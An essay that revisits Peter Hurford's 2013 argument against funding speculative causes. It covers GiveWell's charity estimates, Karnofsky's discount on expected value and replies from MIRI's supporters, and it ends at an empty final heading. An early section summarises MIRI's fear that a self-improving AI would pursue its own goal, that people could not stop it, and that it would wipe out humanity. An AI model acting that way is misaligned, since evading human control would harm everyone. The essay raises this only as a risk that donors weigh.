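# Peter Hurford's "Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes" and AI risk

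## The choice donors faced in 2013

*Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes (And You Should Be Too)* is a 2013 essay by Peter Hurford (now Wildeford), who was then a student active in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. He posted it that summer on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on a blog for effective altruists. He argued that donors should not focus their giving mainly on speculative causes, because nobody could reliably estimate the effects of such work.

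A speculative cause is one supported by reasoning and guesswork, with little or no measured evidence that the work succeeds. Hurford's main example was reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined. Some of the effective altruists he met while living in Oxford thought this work should be the first priority for their donations. Hurford had wavered, and now said he would go back to funding GiveWell's recommended charities, except when donating elsewhere would teach him something about impact.

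### GiveWell and the malaria nets

GiveWell is an American organisation that evaluates charities for donors. It starts from programmes for the global poor that already have good evidence behind them, then investigates the charities that run them. According to GiveWell's *Top Charities* (2013), its staff ask what a charity does, what evidence shows that the work has its intended effect, how much good it does per dollar, and what more money would change. They read internal budgets and monitoring reports, visit the strongest candidates in the field, and publish their reasoning.

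GiveWell (2012) gave its top ranking to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys insecticide-treated bed nets for other organisations to hand out in poor countries. GiveWell also recommended GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people in Kenya and Uganda, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which supports treatment for parasitic worms. The evidence for nets had not changed by November 2013, a few months after Hurford's essay, but GiveWell took the Against Malaria Foundation off its list that month because the foundation could not quickly use more money.

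Hurford put the cost of saving a life with nets at $2,500. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2012) similarly estimates the cost per child's life saved at just under $2,500. It puts the full cost of buying and delivering one net at $5.54, which means roughly 450 nets for each death prevented. Without the foundation's fixed costs, which a further donation would not raise, the cost per life falls to just under $2,300.

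The checks on the work mattered as much to Hurford's argument as the price. The foundation required its partners to count the usable nets in each household beforehand, photograph the distribution, pass on monthly malaria figures from local health centres, and return later to see whether people were using the nets. In Malawi, where the foundation supplied about 268,000 nets for its first large distribution, the partner visited 6% of households six months later and found 90% usage. If families had sold the nets or left them in their wrapping, the charity would have learned of it within half a year and could have changed its methods. This is a feedback loop, in which the results of one action come back soon and clearly enough to correct the next.

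GiveWell warned readers not to take its cost figures literally. In the comments on its December recommendations (GiveWell, 2013), a staff member described an informal test of the model that compared deworming with cash. He entered two sets of values that he thought reasonable, one favouring deworming and the other favouring cash. For one of the two deworming charities, the results differed by a factor of about 300. Hurford's "proven" causes had trials and monitoring behind them, but how much good they did per dollar was still highly debatable.

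### MIRI and its fears

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a small research nonprofit that had called itself the Singularity Institute until early 2013. In its strategy for that year, MIRI (2013) wrote that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence would probably be the most significant event in human history, and that its purpose was to make sure the event went well.

MIRI feared that AI systems would at some point become better than people at designing AI. Each system would then build a better one, until the process produced a machine far more capable than any human. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, summarised the rest of the argument in a long critique of MIRI in 2012. The machine would pursue some goal, and people would be unable to stop it. The things humans value are a tiny part of all the things a machine could aim at, so unless its designers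 took great care over the goal, the machine would in effect wipe humanity out. MIRI responded by researching "Friendly AI", meaning a self-improving system whose values stay humane as it rewrites itself.

During 2013 MIRI cut back its public outreach and turned to the mathematics of this problem, because it thought mathematicians could work on a precisely stated problem without sharing its worries about the future. It planned small workshops at about $5,000 each. The first, held in late 2012 with four participants, had produced a new probabilistic logic that partly got around Tarski's theorem, the classic result that a formal language cannot define its own truth. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute released about as much Friendly AI research that year as in all earlier years combined. A companion post, MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), lists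 its other work: eight papers published by MIRI or aimed at journals, four book chapters, 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts.

So a donor could see what the money had bought, but not whether it had made anyone safer. MIRI acknowledged that it had no quantitative way to measure how well this second body of research met its goals, and offered the author's own impressions instead. Even on questions such as when advanced AI would arrive, it thought that "10 PhD theses worth of work" might be done before the evidence shifted the odds by a factor of two, whereas the nets charity had waited six months for its first survey.

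Karnofsky had already complained about this. He thought complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, and he criticised the institute for passing up chances to test itself, such as by producing something outsiders would recognise as an achievement. Yet he called existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy. A donor could share his low opinion of MIRI in 2012 and still want to fund someone to work on the problem.

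### The arithmetic of extinction

The case for funding such work despite the missing evidence rests on expected value, the sum of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. As an invented example, suppose that a $1 million donation lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 7 billion people alive, the donation saves 7,000 lives in expectation, at about $143 each, or about one-seventeenth the cost of saving a life with nets.

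If the estimate is 1,000 times too high, the same donation saves seven lives in expectation, at about $143,000 each, and nets would save far more lives for the same money. If only people alive today count, the choice therefore depends on whether the estimate is more than about 17 times too high, and nobody had the data to check that.

Counting future people changes the comparison again, because extinction would also prevent every later life. If the invented example includes 1,000 future people for each person now alive, the cost falls to about 14 cents per life on the original estimate. With the thousandfold error included, it is about $143 again. A larger assumed future population can outweigh a larger error. Dickens (2016), in *On Priors*, an essay on how to compare causes of this kind, started from an estimate of 10^40 for work on AI safety, on a scale where giving to GiveDirectly scores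 1.

Some donors went further and held that any chance of success, however small, would justify a gift. Karnofsky reported that MIRI's best-known figures rejected that version of the argument, as he did. But the more moderate version still requires a donor to act on guesses multiplied together, and he had a general objection to doing that.

### Karnofsky's discount

Karnofsky set out the objection in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He compared a restaurant whose three online reviews average five stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, because three reviews are weak evidence and most restaurants are not perfect. He wanted donors to treat charities the same way. They should begin with a prior, a view of how much good such actions usually do, and adjust it only as far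 as a new estimate's reliability warrants. His own prior was sceptical. In GiveWell's experience, the more closely its staff examined a cost-effectiveness figure, the more unwarranted optimism they found.

Even if estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, a donor who searches for the most impressive one will tend to choose one that is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with several options that are all worth exactly zero. If the estimates contain random error, some will come out above zero, and a person who picks the highest will be disappointed even though no single estimate was biased.

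Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the correction for GiveWell. Let the prior follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let the estimate be m, with normally distributed error of standard deviation s. Then:

corrected mean = (μ/σ² + m/s²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/s²)

The result is an average of the prior and the estimate, with less weight on the less certain one. Amodei's example was men's height, with a mean of 69 inches and a standard deviation of 3. A measurement with an error of 30 inches puts Allan at 100 inches and Bob at 20. Averaging with the prior corrects these to 69.3 and 68.5.

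Charities' effects may differ by large multiples, so it makes more sense to work in powers of ten. On this scale the typical charity, 1x, is 0, while 10x is 1 and 1,000x is 3. Suppose the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 1,000x.

- If the error also has a standard deviation of 1, a factor of ten either way, the corrected value is (0 + 3) ÷ (1 + 1) = 1.5, which is about 32x.
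- If the error has a standard deviation of 3, a factor of 1,000 either way, it is (0 + 3/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 0.3, which is about 2x.

The rougher estimate ends up adding almost no information. The 32x and 2x figures are the medians of the corrected distributions. The means, which matter to someone who maximises expected value, are higher because a few very large values pull them up. They are about 119x and 22x, compared with about 14x for the prior. The discount appears on either measure, but it is smaller when using means.

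Karnofsky went further in discussing "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens some enormous harm. He concluded that the larger the threatened harm, the less the threat should count. He worked on the ordinary scale, with a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1, and assumed that the error grows in proportion to the claim. A claim of size X then has a corrected value of X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 at X = 10 and about 0.001 at X = 1,000.

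This depends heavily on the shape of the prior. On a normal curve, extreme values are so rare that a claim of one is almost certainly an error. A curve with fatter tails makes extreme values uncommon but credible, so it shrinks high estimates less. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, which also recommended charities, raised this point in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, but denied that a normal or log-normal curve (one that is normal in powers of ten, as in the example above) was right for cases like the mugger's. Karnofsky replied that such a curve was a better approximation than Ord allowed, and that most of his own argument did not depend on it.

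Dickens later quantified the difference. Assuming an error of two powers of ten, a narrow log-normal prior cut the 10^40 estimate for AI safety to about 225 times the value of GiveDirectly. A fat-tailed Pareto prior, which fits the sizes of cities and personal fortunes, left it at about 94 quadrillion times. Dickens preferred the log-normal, partly because the other answer was impossible to believe, and conceded that this was not great reasoning. It comes close to choosing the prior to get the desired result. The log-normal estimate for AI safety was also still far above the estimate of about 6 for malaria nets under the same prior, so even the harsher discount did not put nets ahead once the estimate included future people.

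Carl Shulman, who was a MIRI researcher in 2013, objected that evidence cannot correct a model's shape if that shape is fixed. He wrote that evidence that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years is evidence that many actions may have very large long-run effects. He proposed mixing several shapes and using evidence to adjust the weight given to each.

Karnofsky never claimed to know the right prior. He trusted his intuitions more than the formula, which he used mainly to show why rough calculations should not decide where money goes. Hurford adopted that argument. He expected the large benefits claimed for speculative causes to shrink under investigation, as several of the estimates GiveWell had examined did.

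### What Hurford granted

Hurford agreed with supporters of existential risk work that the far future was "by far" the most important thing to consider, and pointed readers to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Nick Beckstead for the reasons. He also agreed that people alive now can influence it. But he doubted that anyone could do so reliably, because they had only guesses about what the far future would be like and further guesses about how to change it. He admitted that the long-term effects of donating to GiveWell's charities were unclear too, and defended those donations on the basis of their near-term benefit.

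## Hurford's case for discounting speculative causes

Without trial results, a donor to a speculative cause has to judge a plan by whether it sounds likely to work. Hurford gave three examples. Exchange programmes between the US and China might build goodwill and so prevent a nuclear war. Papers from MIRI might help make a future superintelligence benevolent. Faster economic growth might leave later generations better equipped for whatever threatens them. He said that all three arguments rely on common sense, which he argued often fails even on problems that are much easier to study.

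### Programmes that should have worked

Hurford's first evidence was a quiz in Benjamin Todd's *Social interventions gone wrong*, in which readers guess which of eight social programmes helped, which had no effect and which did harm. One programme, Scared Straight, had prisoners serving life sentences try to frighten delinquent children away from crime, and it made things worse. Another, the Even Start Family Literacy Program, offered literacy teaching and reading activities for parents and children, and had no effect. Hurford wrote that very few people do well on the quiz.

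A commenter asked whether Todd had picked the programmes at random or for their surprising results. In the LessWrong discussion of *Social interventions gone wrong*, one reader reported getting all eight right, and another noted that only two of the programmes had worked. Clearer Thinking (2016), which makes online tools for better reasoning, later published a similar quiz and said it had picked ten programmes with especially clear conclusions. Quizzes like these show that plausible plans can fail, but they don't measure how often this happens.

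*The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (1987), by the sociologist Peter Rossi, offers better support because it summarises two decades of evaluations. Most found marginal effects at best, and many found none. Even so, a low success rate justifies only a moderate discount. If a speculative project had the same two-in-eight chance of working as the programmes in Todd's quiz, its expected value would be a quarter of the value of a certain success. Supporters of existential risk work claimed advantages far larger than a factor of four.

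### Estimates that shrank

Hurford therefore needed evidence of bigger errors, and he found it in GiveWell's work. He wrote that GiveWell ended up disappointed whenever it looked closely at a popular claim of high impact.

Many people had repeated the claim that the Fred Hollows Foundation, an Australian eye charity, could cure blindness for $50. In 2008, GiveWell's *Preventing blindness* drew on the foundation's survey of 65 surgery patients in Cambodia. Of these, 44% had been able to work before the operation, usually because they were blind in only one eye or had some sight in both, and 77% were over 60. GiveWell (2010) then asked how the foundation counted the cases of blindness it averted. GiveWell received a worked example for one location but could not confirm the totals.

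In 2017, GiveWell's *Update on our views on cataract surgery* gave a rough cost of $1,000 for each severe visual impairment reversed, 20 times the old figure. The new figure includes the cost of finding patients. GiveWell also set it high because its estimates tend to become less favorable as its staff work on them. In 2021, the Fred Hollows Foundation rechecked its own price of $25 per operation and stood by it. Both figures could be right, since many operations do not cure a blind person.

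VillageReach, which improved the supply of vaccines to clinics in Mozambique, was GiveWell's top-rated charity from 2009 until well into 2011. GiveWell had estimated that it saved a life for under $1,000, based mainly on a rise in vaccination rates in one province during its pilot project. In 2012, GiveWell's *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* pointed out that rates had also risen in a neighbouring province, and that foreign donors had been paying into government health funds that both provinces might have spent on vaccines. GiveWell could no longer say with confidence that VillageReach had caused the increase. It looked for people who remembered the period, but its *Investigation of alternative hypotheses for vaccination coverage increases during VillageReach's pilot project* (2013) reports that it learned little, possibly because too much time had passed.

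The largest correction came from clerical mistakes. A 2006 report on global health priorities, funded mainly by the Gates Foundation, put the cost of treating intestinal worms at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is roughly a year of healthy life. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes how its staff obtained the spreadsheet in 2011 and found five errors. Nearly all the benefit came from curing one mental impairment caused by one type of worm, and three of the errors exaggerated it:

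- The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of the impairment as having it, when only about 5% did. This inflated the number of cases by a factor of 20.
- It applied the number of cases expected among a million children to about 209,000 children, which inflated the rate by a further factor of five.
- Someone had swapped two severity weights, so a mild impairment counted as nearly as bad as blindness. This made each case look about 19 times too severe.

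Correcting all five errors raised the estimated cost to $326.43 per DALY, about 96 times the original. Hurford stopped there, but GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too pessimistic about deworming. Allowing for long-term effects lowered it to $138.28, and GiveWell's own best estimate was $30 to $80, which would make the original too low by a factor of about 9 to 23.

Deworming has since lost support for other reasons. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* showed that GiveWell assumed treated children's earnings gains would last 40 years without shrinking, which conflicted with the main study's data. GiveWell dropped deworming from its top charities in 2022 because the impact was too uncertain, according to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*. GiveWell (2025) no longer treats deworming as a priority. It is ending its support in Pakistan and in Kenya, where the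 share of people infected with intestinal worms fell from about 32% in 2012 to 6% a decade later, but it still funds the work in Nigeria.

### Which way the errors run

GiveWell now compares its forecasts for old grants with what seems to have happened. Its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers the first two grants below, and its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) adds the other two.

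| Grant | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cash incentives for vaccination, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 deaths averted |
| Vitamin A supplements, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 deaths averted |
| Chlorine dispensers for drinking water | About half of people use them | About a sixth use them |
| Malaria nets, Democratic Republic of Congo | Highly cost-effective | As forecast or slightly better |

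The result for nets is less certain than it appears in the table. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* reports that children born just after a net campaign had 16% lower mortality than those born just before, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true difference could be zero.

So closer examination does not always lower an estimate. The difference probably lies in how the cases were chosen. The claims Hurford cited had become popular because they were so impressive, and impressive estimates are the most likely to be too high. GiveWell, by contrast, had examined the grants in the table before making them. Like Hurford's examples, the claims about AI risk that a donor would have seen in 2013 had striking numbers that no one had checked, so some discount was reasonable.

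We can't tell from the health figures how large the discount should be. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, commenting on the deworming errors, thought there was only about a 10% chance that simple computational mistakes had thrown off another highly rated estimate in the same report by a factor of 100. He also said that GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* gave no good reason to avoid making estimates where none existed, such as for existential risk. Knowing that a severity weight was swapped is little help in judging the odds that a mathematics workshop will make AI safer. A guess at those odds could be off by much more than a factor of 100, in either direction.

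The corrections also complicate Hurford's claim that global health has the feedback that speculative causes lack. GiveWell wrote that in aid "one can use a completely wrong figure indefinitely without ever finding out". The $3.41 figure went uncorrected for five years, until it was exposed by an audit of the spreadsheet rather than by any result from the field. The charity's own monitoring overstated how many people used the chlorine dispensers, and GiveWell learned this only because it had funded a separate study in some of the same areas. People working in global health can get feedback if they pay to collect it, whereas in 2013 a donor could not have bought a comparable check on whether a project had lowered the risk of extinction.

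### Experts without feedback

Estimating the value of existential risk work also means predicting events decades or centuries away. Hurford cited the psychologist James Shanteau, who in 1992 compared expert performance across fields. Astronomers, livestock judges and chess masters did well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers did badly. Shanteau attributed the difference to the task, arguing that experts do better when they judge things that stay the same, can analyse the problem objectively and learn how their earlier judgements turned out. They do worse when they have to predict human behaviour.

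In a 2009 paper, Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the skilled intuition of firefighters, reached a similar conclusion. An expert's intuition deserves trust only if the field is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. Confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as confident when neither condition holds.

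Predictions about the long-run effects of AI research meet neither condition. But these findings mainly concern intuitive judgement, and not every claim about AI depends on intuition. A commenter who had studied AI forecasts agreed that expert opinion about when AI would arrive was nearly worthless. He thought claims about how advanced AI would behave were more solid, because they relied more on arguments than on expertise. No one had foreseen when the iPhone would appear, he wrote, but it still followed the ordinary economics of copying and competition.

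Weak expertise also makes an estimate unreliable, but not necessarily too high. To justify a discount, Hurford needed either a sceptical starting point like Karnofsky's or a reason to think people tend to be too optimistic.

### Hopeful errors and broad improvements

He listed five biases that could make people too hopeful. People expect their projects to turn out better than they do (optimism bias) and overestimate how much they control (control bias). They are drawn to impressive claims, which Hurford called "wow factor" bias, because saving the world is more exciting than buying a net. Selection bias affects their search for precedents, because people remember successful attempts to shape the future and forget failures. They also overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen (the conjunction fallacy). If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success,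 the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

The last point is sound, but it reduces the estimate only by a factor of about three. It also assumes a single route to success. If three independent routes each have a 35% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 73%.

Hurford acknowledged that other biases work against speculative causes. People dislike unknown odds (ambiguity aversion), dismiss ideas that sound absurd, and fail to care much more about a million deaths than about a thousand. He had no measurement of which biases were stronger, but he expected the optimistic ones to be, because no feedback would correct them. An over-optimistic bed net charity eventually sees its survey results, while an equally optimistic existential risk charity may never learn that it was wrong. But a donor who wrongly dismisses a risk also gets no correction, at least until it is too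 late.

Commenters criticized the "wow factor" in particular. They pointed out that the world spends vastly more on poverty and disease than on existential risk, so the general bias seemed to be against work on existential risk. Hurford replied that he meant the status of such work among effective altruists and LessWrong readers, and that he would edit the essay to make this clear.

Some donors hoped to avoid detailed predictions by improving society's general ability to cope, through better education, better academic research or the spread of effective altruism. Hurford agreed that such changes would help, but argued that donors still have to fund a particular organisation with a particular plan, which raises the same questions about whether the plan works and what it costs. Evaluators can test whether an education programme raises test scores, but they would still have to guess how higher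 scores affect humanity's survival.

### A lottery with no stated odds

Hurford then compared the decision to fund a speculative cause to a lottery with a $2 ticket and a $100 prize. The chance of winning is unknown, but it lies somewhere between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. He found both bets unappealing.

If the chance of winning is p, the expected profit is $100 × p − $2, so the ticket breaks even at 1 in 50. At 1 in 150 the player loses $1.33 on average, and at 1 in 10 the player gains $8. If every probability between those two is equally likely, the average chance of winning is about 5.3% and the expected profit is $3.33. If the uncertainty is instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to low odds, the expected profit is still about $1.45.

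A player who only maximises expected value should therefore buy the ticket on either assumption. Refusing it requires another principle, such as extra caution when the odds are unknown. That looks very much like ambiguity aversion, which Hurford had listed as a bias against speculative causes.

One commenter suggested a different reason for refusing. A lottery's operator sets the rules to profit from the players, so hidden odds are probably bad odds. A charity trying to prevent extinction has no such reason to want its donors to lose, although it does compete for their money and can choose which numbers to show them. Another commenter preferred a comparison to buying stock in a technology start-up with an unfamiliar product, where a higher risk comes with a higher possible return. But start-up investors usually find out within some years whether they were right, and can learn from the result.

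Hurford's example becomes stronger if the player has a better use for the money, as a donor who could buy nets does. Suppose the $2 could instead buy something certain to be worth $5. The ticket's expected prize is $5.33 if all probabilities in the range are equally likely, but only $3.45 if the uncertainty is spread over powers of ten. The ticket is the better choice only under the first assumption, and the lottery gives the player no basis for choosing between the two assumptions.

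### Safety margins

Supporters of speculative causes sometimes replied that the work would still be worth funding even if their estimates were 1,000 times too high. Hurford answered with an example from *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the forecaster Nate Silver's book about failed predictions.

Suppose an investment loses money only if five home loans all default, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. If the loans are independent, the chance of losing money is 0.05^5, or 1 in 3.2 million. If they are perfectly correlated, perhaps because one housing crash would ruin all the borrowers, the chance is 5%, or 1 in 20. An investor who assumes the loans are independent when they are perfectly correlated would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of 160,000, even after estimating each loan's risk correctly.

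Before the financial crisis, the rating agency Moody's sometimes raised its estimate of default risk for its safest securities by 50% as a precaution. Defaults turned out to be about 200 times as common as the rating agencies had claimed. Since such large errors were possible in finance despite its data and experience, Hurford saw little reason to trust a thousandfold margin on a guess about the far future.

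The example shows that a margin for error in a model's inputs may not protect against a mistake in its structure. But such a mistake can lead us to underestimate a cause's value as well as overestimate it. If five safeguards against a catastrophe each have a 5% chance of failing, and they share a weakness, the catastrophe is up to 160,000 times more likely than if they failed independently. Work to prevent it could then be far more valuable than it seemed. Correlation also weakens Hurford's point about ten steps, because if the steps succeed or fail together, the chance of success is 90%, not 35%.

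### Paying to learn

Hurford made one exception, for donations that provide useful information. These can be worthwhile even if their direct effect is doubtful, because what donors learn improves later decisions. He described this as a balance between exploring (spending to find out which options are best) and exploiting (funding the best option known so far). He wanted donors to explore whenever they had a real opportunity.

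Hurford thought opportunities to learn from donations were rare. Many promising organisations did not measure their results well enough, or share enough information, for donors to learn from them. Others already had all the money they needed, so donors would learn nothing more by giving extra. Most donors also lacked the time and knowledge to judge what they might learn from a project. Hurford suggested that committed effective altruists make small donations to the movement's own organisations and press them to measure their work, and that foundations and specialists handle large research programmes. He also thought donors could learn from giving to GiveWell's charities, because they could practise on well-understood problems before moving to harder ones.

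VillageReach was one of the exceptions, since it measured its results and shared them. When GiveWell lost confidence in the pilot, it still praised the charity for collecting meaningful data and sharing bad news. It said it was seriously considering recommending donations for that reason, but it never did. GiveWell made a similar choice with its deworming grants in India, most of which began between 2015 and 2018. According to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), it did not pay for surveys of how many children were getting treatment before the work began, because it was then more focused on immediate impact than on learning. Its best guess is now that each dollar did 8 times as much good as its benchmark for comparing grants, with a range from 2 times in its pessimistic scenario to 16 times in its optimistic one. The benchmark rests on an older, lower estimate of what cash transfers achieve.

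## Replies from MIRI's supporters and others, and what Hurford conceded

In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his essay, now under the name Wildeford, Hurford thanks Nick Beckstead, Carl Shulman, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and others for their feedback, and says that some of them might strongly disagree with him. Many readers disagreed, and their objections led him to change his position within weeks.

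### Proven by what measure?

Hurford had granted that the far future matters most, so one commenter asked why the malaria nets charity counted as a proven cause. Trials show that nets save children's lives, but hardly anyone had studied how saving those lives affects the world centuries later. Another commenter thought supporters had made a stronger case for the long-run benefits of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, than anyone had made for nets.

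Hurford replied that nets were proven in the near term and speculative in the long term. His critic compared this to buying the first television in a shop because you can see it, when a better one is for sale online. Hurford answered that online shops list their prices, and that funding work on the far future was more like visiting a shop where some televisions cost $100 and the rest had random prices.

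But for a donor who judges by the far future, the good that bed nets do per dollar is uncertain too. Hurford could still defend nets by valuing the lives saved now for their own sake, or by arguing that attempts to steer the far future mostly fail, so donors give up little by ignoring them. He relied on both arguments, but the second was the claim in dispute.

Another reader shared Hurford's doubts but not his conclusion. This reader wrote that nets reliably did a modest amount of good, and that nobody yet knew which projects would do far more. The reader asked why anyone should buy nets instead of paying for research to find those better projects. Hurford agreed and said he had meant to make this point in his remarks on the value of information.

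### What counts as speculative?

One commenter asked whether "speculative" covered political advocacy, climate change, research into research methods, or anything GiveWell had not recommended. The commenter also did not want to accept an argument implying that well-informed donors should not have funded GiveWell in its early days.

Hurford replied that a cause stops being speculative once good enough evidence shows its impact, and that this evidence does not have to come from a randomised trial. He said GiveWell had shown its worth by recording how much money it moved and by building a reputation for good research. He agreed about early GiveWell, and said he wanted people to fund promising projects as long as everyone would later see whether they had succeeded.

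Hurford also thought people could learn more by working for a speculative organisation than by donating to it. A reader objected that a donation can pay for an employee who gathers the same information. Hurford accepted this in principle, but said few people wanted to gather and report such information.

### Neglect and deadlines

After readers objected that the world spends very little on existential risk work, Hurford narrowed his claim about its status to his own community. Some doubted even this narrower claim because neither GiveWell nor the philosopher Peter Singer, both with large followings, had campaigned on the issue. But one commenter admitted that the "wow factor" had pushed them into a job at the Future of Humanity Institute.

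Low funding is also weak evidence of bias against a cause. As another reader pointed out, people have cared for the blind for millennia, but the main extinction risks became clear only recently. Low funding does suggest, however, that extra money could achieve more. Yudkowsky compared this to pulling on a rope, where one more person adds little if many are already pulling, and hardly anyone was pulling on this one.

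In another reply, a MIRI donor agreed with most of the essay but thought Hurford was wrong to group AI with vague hopes of improving the future. AI seemed much closer than a precise account of human values that a machine could follow, and the donor believed people would go extinct if AI came first. The donor would also have funded exchange programmes between the US and China if there had been equally good reason to think that feelings between the two countries would decide humanity's fate this century.

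A specific danger leaves less to guess about than "the challenges of the far future". But nobody knew when the danger would arrive, and even knowing that would not have shown that MIRI's workshops helped to prepare for it in time.

### How would anyone know if MIRI were useless?

One reader asked people to imagine that MIRI was plausible but useless, like the failed programmes in Todd's quiz, and to say how it would differ from the MIRI they knew.

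Another commenter replied that the signs would depend on why MIRI's work was useless. If MIRI had the wrong methods, its research would yield less and less whatever it tried, while outsiders made surprising progress on the same problems. Reputable reviewers would keep rejecting its assumptions, and academics would come to regard its researchers as cranks for sound mathematical reasons. If Friendly AI was impossible, someone might prove that a self-modifying AI cannot have stable, predictable values. The commenter added that many of the possible disproofs would involve the end of human life.

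So MIRI's supporters could name signs that would count against it. But most of these signs would take years to appear, and they test whether the research is good, not whether it lowers the risk. Even if none of them appeared, MIRI could still fail because the people building AI ignored its work.

The same commenter proposed giving MIRI $150 million for foundational research and waiting 15 to 20 years for the results. At Hurford's figure of $2,500 per life saved, spending that money on nets would save 60,000 people, if all of it could be used at that price. That is a lot to spend on research, especially when the results might come too late.

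Hurford suggested outside review as a cheaper option. A commenter from MIRI doubted that it would settle much, because most reviewers would not know the arguments well enough. The commenter imagined ten leading AI experts studying MIRI's case for two weeks and rejecting it mainly because of the Chinese room argument, which holds that running a program is not enough for understanding. That objection does not answer the concern, since a machine could be dangerous without understanding anything. If MIRI had tried hard to draw out better objections and found none, the commenter wrote, it should then become more confident.

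Critics thought this made MIRI's position impossible to refute. One said it sounded as if MIRI would conclude from an unwelcome verdict only that it had picked the wrong experts. Another suspected that MIRI would also take it as a good sign if the experts engaged seriously with its arguments.

That was not quite fair, because criticism had already changed minds at MIRI. In 2012 Paul Christiano, who had just finished his undergraduate degree, challenged Yudkowsky's confidence that AI would improve itself very rapidly once it reached a certain level. Yudkowsky and the commenter came to see the question as open. But the commenter acknowledged that outsiders had little reason to trust an unknown graduate over better-known experts. Most donors therefore could not tell whether MIRI had drawn the right lesson from such a review.

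### The odds of success

Yudkowsky had argued that MIRI had a medium probability of success. Hurford asked what that estimate was based on in a separate LessWrong thread, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013). Yudkowsky answered that nobody else seemed to be doing similar work, and that paying mathematicians to study a problem normally leads to progress. For him, success meant building a Friendly AI, although he would also be satisfied if others later built on MIRI's research.

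A commenter called Furcas replied that progress would not be enough, because MIRI was racing people who had the easier task of building an AI that need not be friendly, and getting 80% of the way would be worthless if everyone died first. Yudkowsky then said that people sometimes do what seems impossible, but that he did not know how to estimate the chance of that. He suggested working out the odds after MIRI had succeeded. His reply was a reason to keep trying, but it gave donors no grounds for believing that MIRI had a medium probability of success.

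Shulman gave a better defence. He thought "medium probability" greatly overstated the chance that MIRI would make the difference between survival and extinction, but he still considered MIRI worth funding. He pointed out that most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine will not invent one, but their work is still worthwhile.

He compared MIRI with asteroid tracking, on which governments had spent more than $100 million. The danger was an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, with odds of about 1 in 100 million per year, or roughly 1 in a million over a century. If removing that century of risk was worth $100 million, a $1 million donation to MIRI would need to lower the risk of extinction by only 1 in 100 million to be worthwhile.

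That bar is so low that no evidence could show whether MIRI had cleared it. And governments' willingness to pay for asteroid tracking does not prove that it was a good use of money. Asteroid tracking also has a clear measure of progress without a controlled trial, which MIRI's work on existential risk lacked. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found and calculate where they will go. Shulman noted in another thread that they had tracked all the dinosaur-killers and more than 90% of the asteroids about a kilometre across.

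### Soares's answer in 2015

Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director in June 2015 and took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum the following week. Asked about Hurford's essay, Soares denied that AI safety was a speculative cause. He argued that nobody would call it speculative to propose work on containing nuclear reactions in 1942, with the Manhattan Project under way, and that companies and researchers were now spending billions of dollars a year to make AI more capable. He admitted it was hard to weigh this danger against children dying of malaria, but his rough calculations favoured work on AI.

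The analogy shows that people can foresee a danger before the technology exists. But Hurford had called the work "speculative", not the danger, and physicists in 1942 knew much more about what they had to contain. Nobody in 2015 knew what design an advanced AI would have. In the *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) held for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, one participant expected the fastest route to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs. That would look very different from a system designed for safety from the start, so MIRI might have been working on safety for a kind of AI that nobody was going to build.

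Soares next objected that Hurford had compared MIRI with the wrong kind of project. People often fail when they try to change society, he argued, but they have a good record of building mathematical foundations for new fields. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing did it for computing, Claude Shannon for information theory and Andrey Kolmogorov for probability.

This is a fair reply to the quiz about social programmes. But these are famous successes, and Hurford had warned that people forget the failures. Soares had no count of successes or failures, and said he would welcome an attempt to make one. MIRI also needed more than good mathematics. Elsewhere in the session, Soares named policy and international coordination as badly neglected, because somebody has to make sure that the AI that people actually build is safe. That is a social problem, so it belongs with the social programmes, which have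 a poor record.

He also argued that if any one team is unlikely to succeed, donors should fund more teams. If ten independent teams each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. That is eight times the chance of a single team at ten times the cost, so ten teams are slightly worse value than one. The argument works only if success is valuable enough to justify funding the first team, and it fails if all ten share the same mistaken assumption.

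### Proof as feedback

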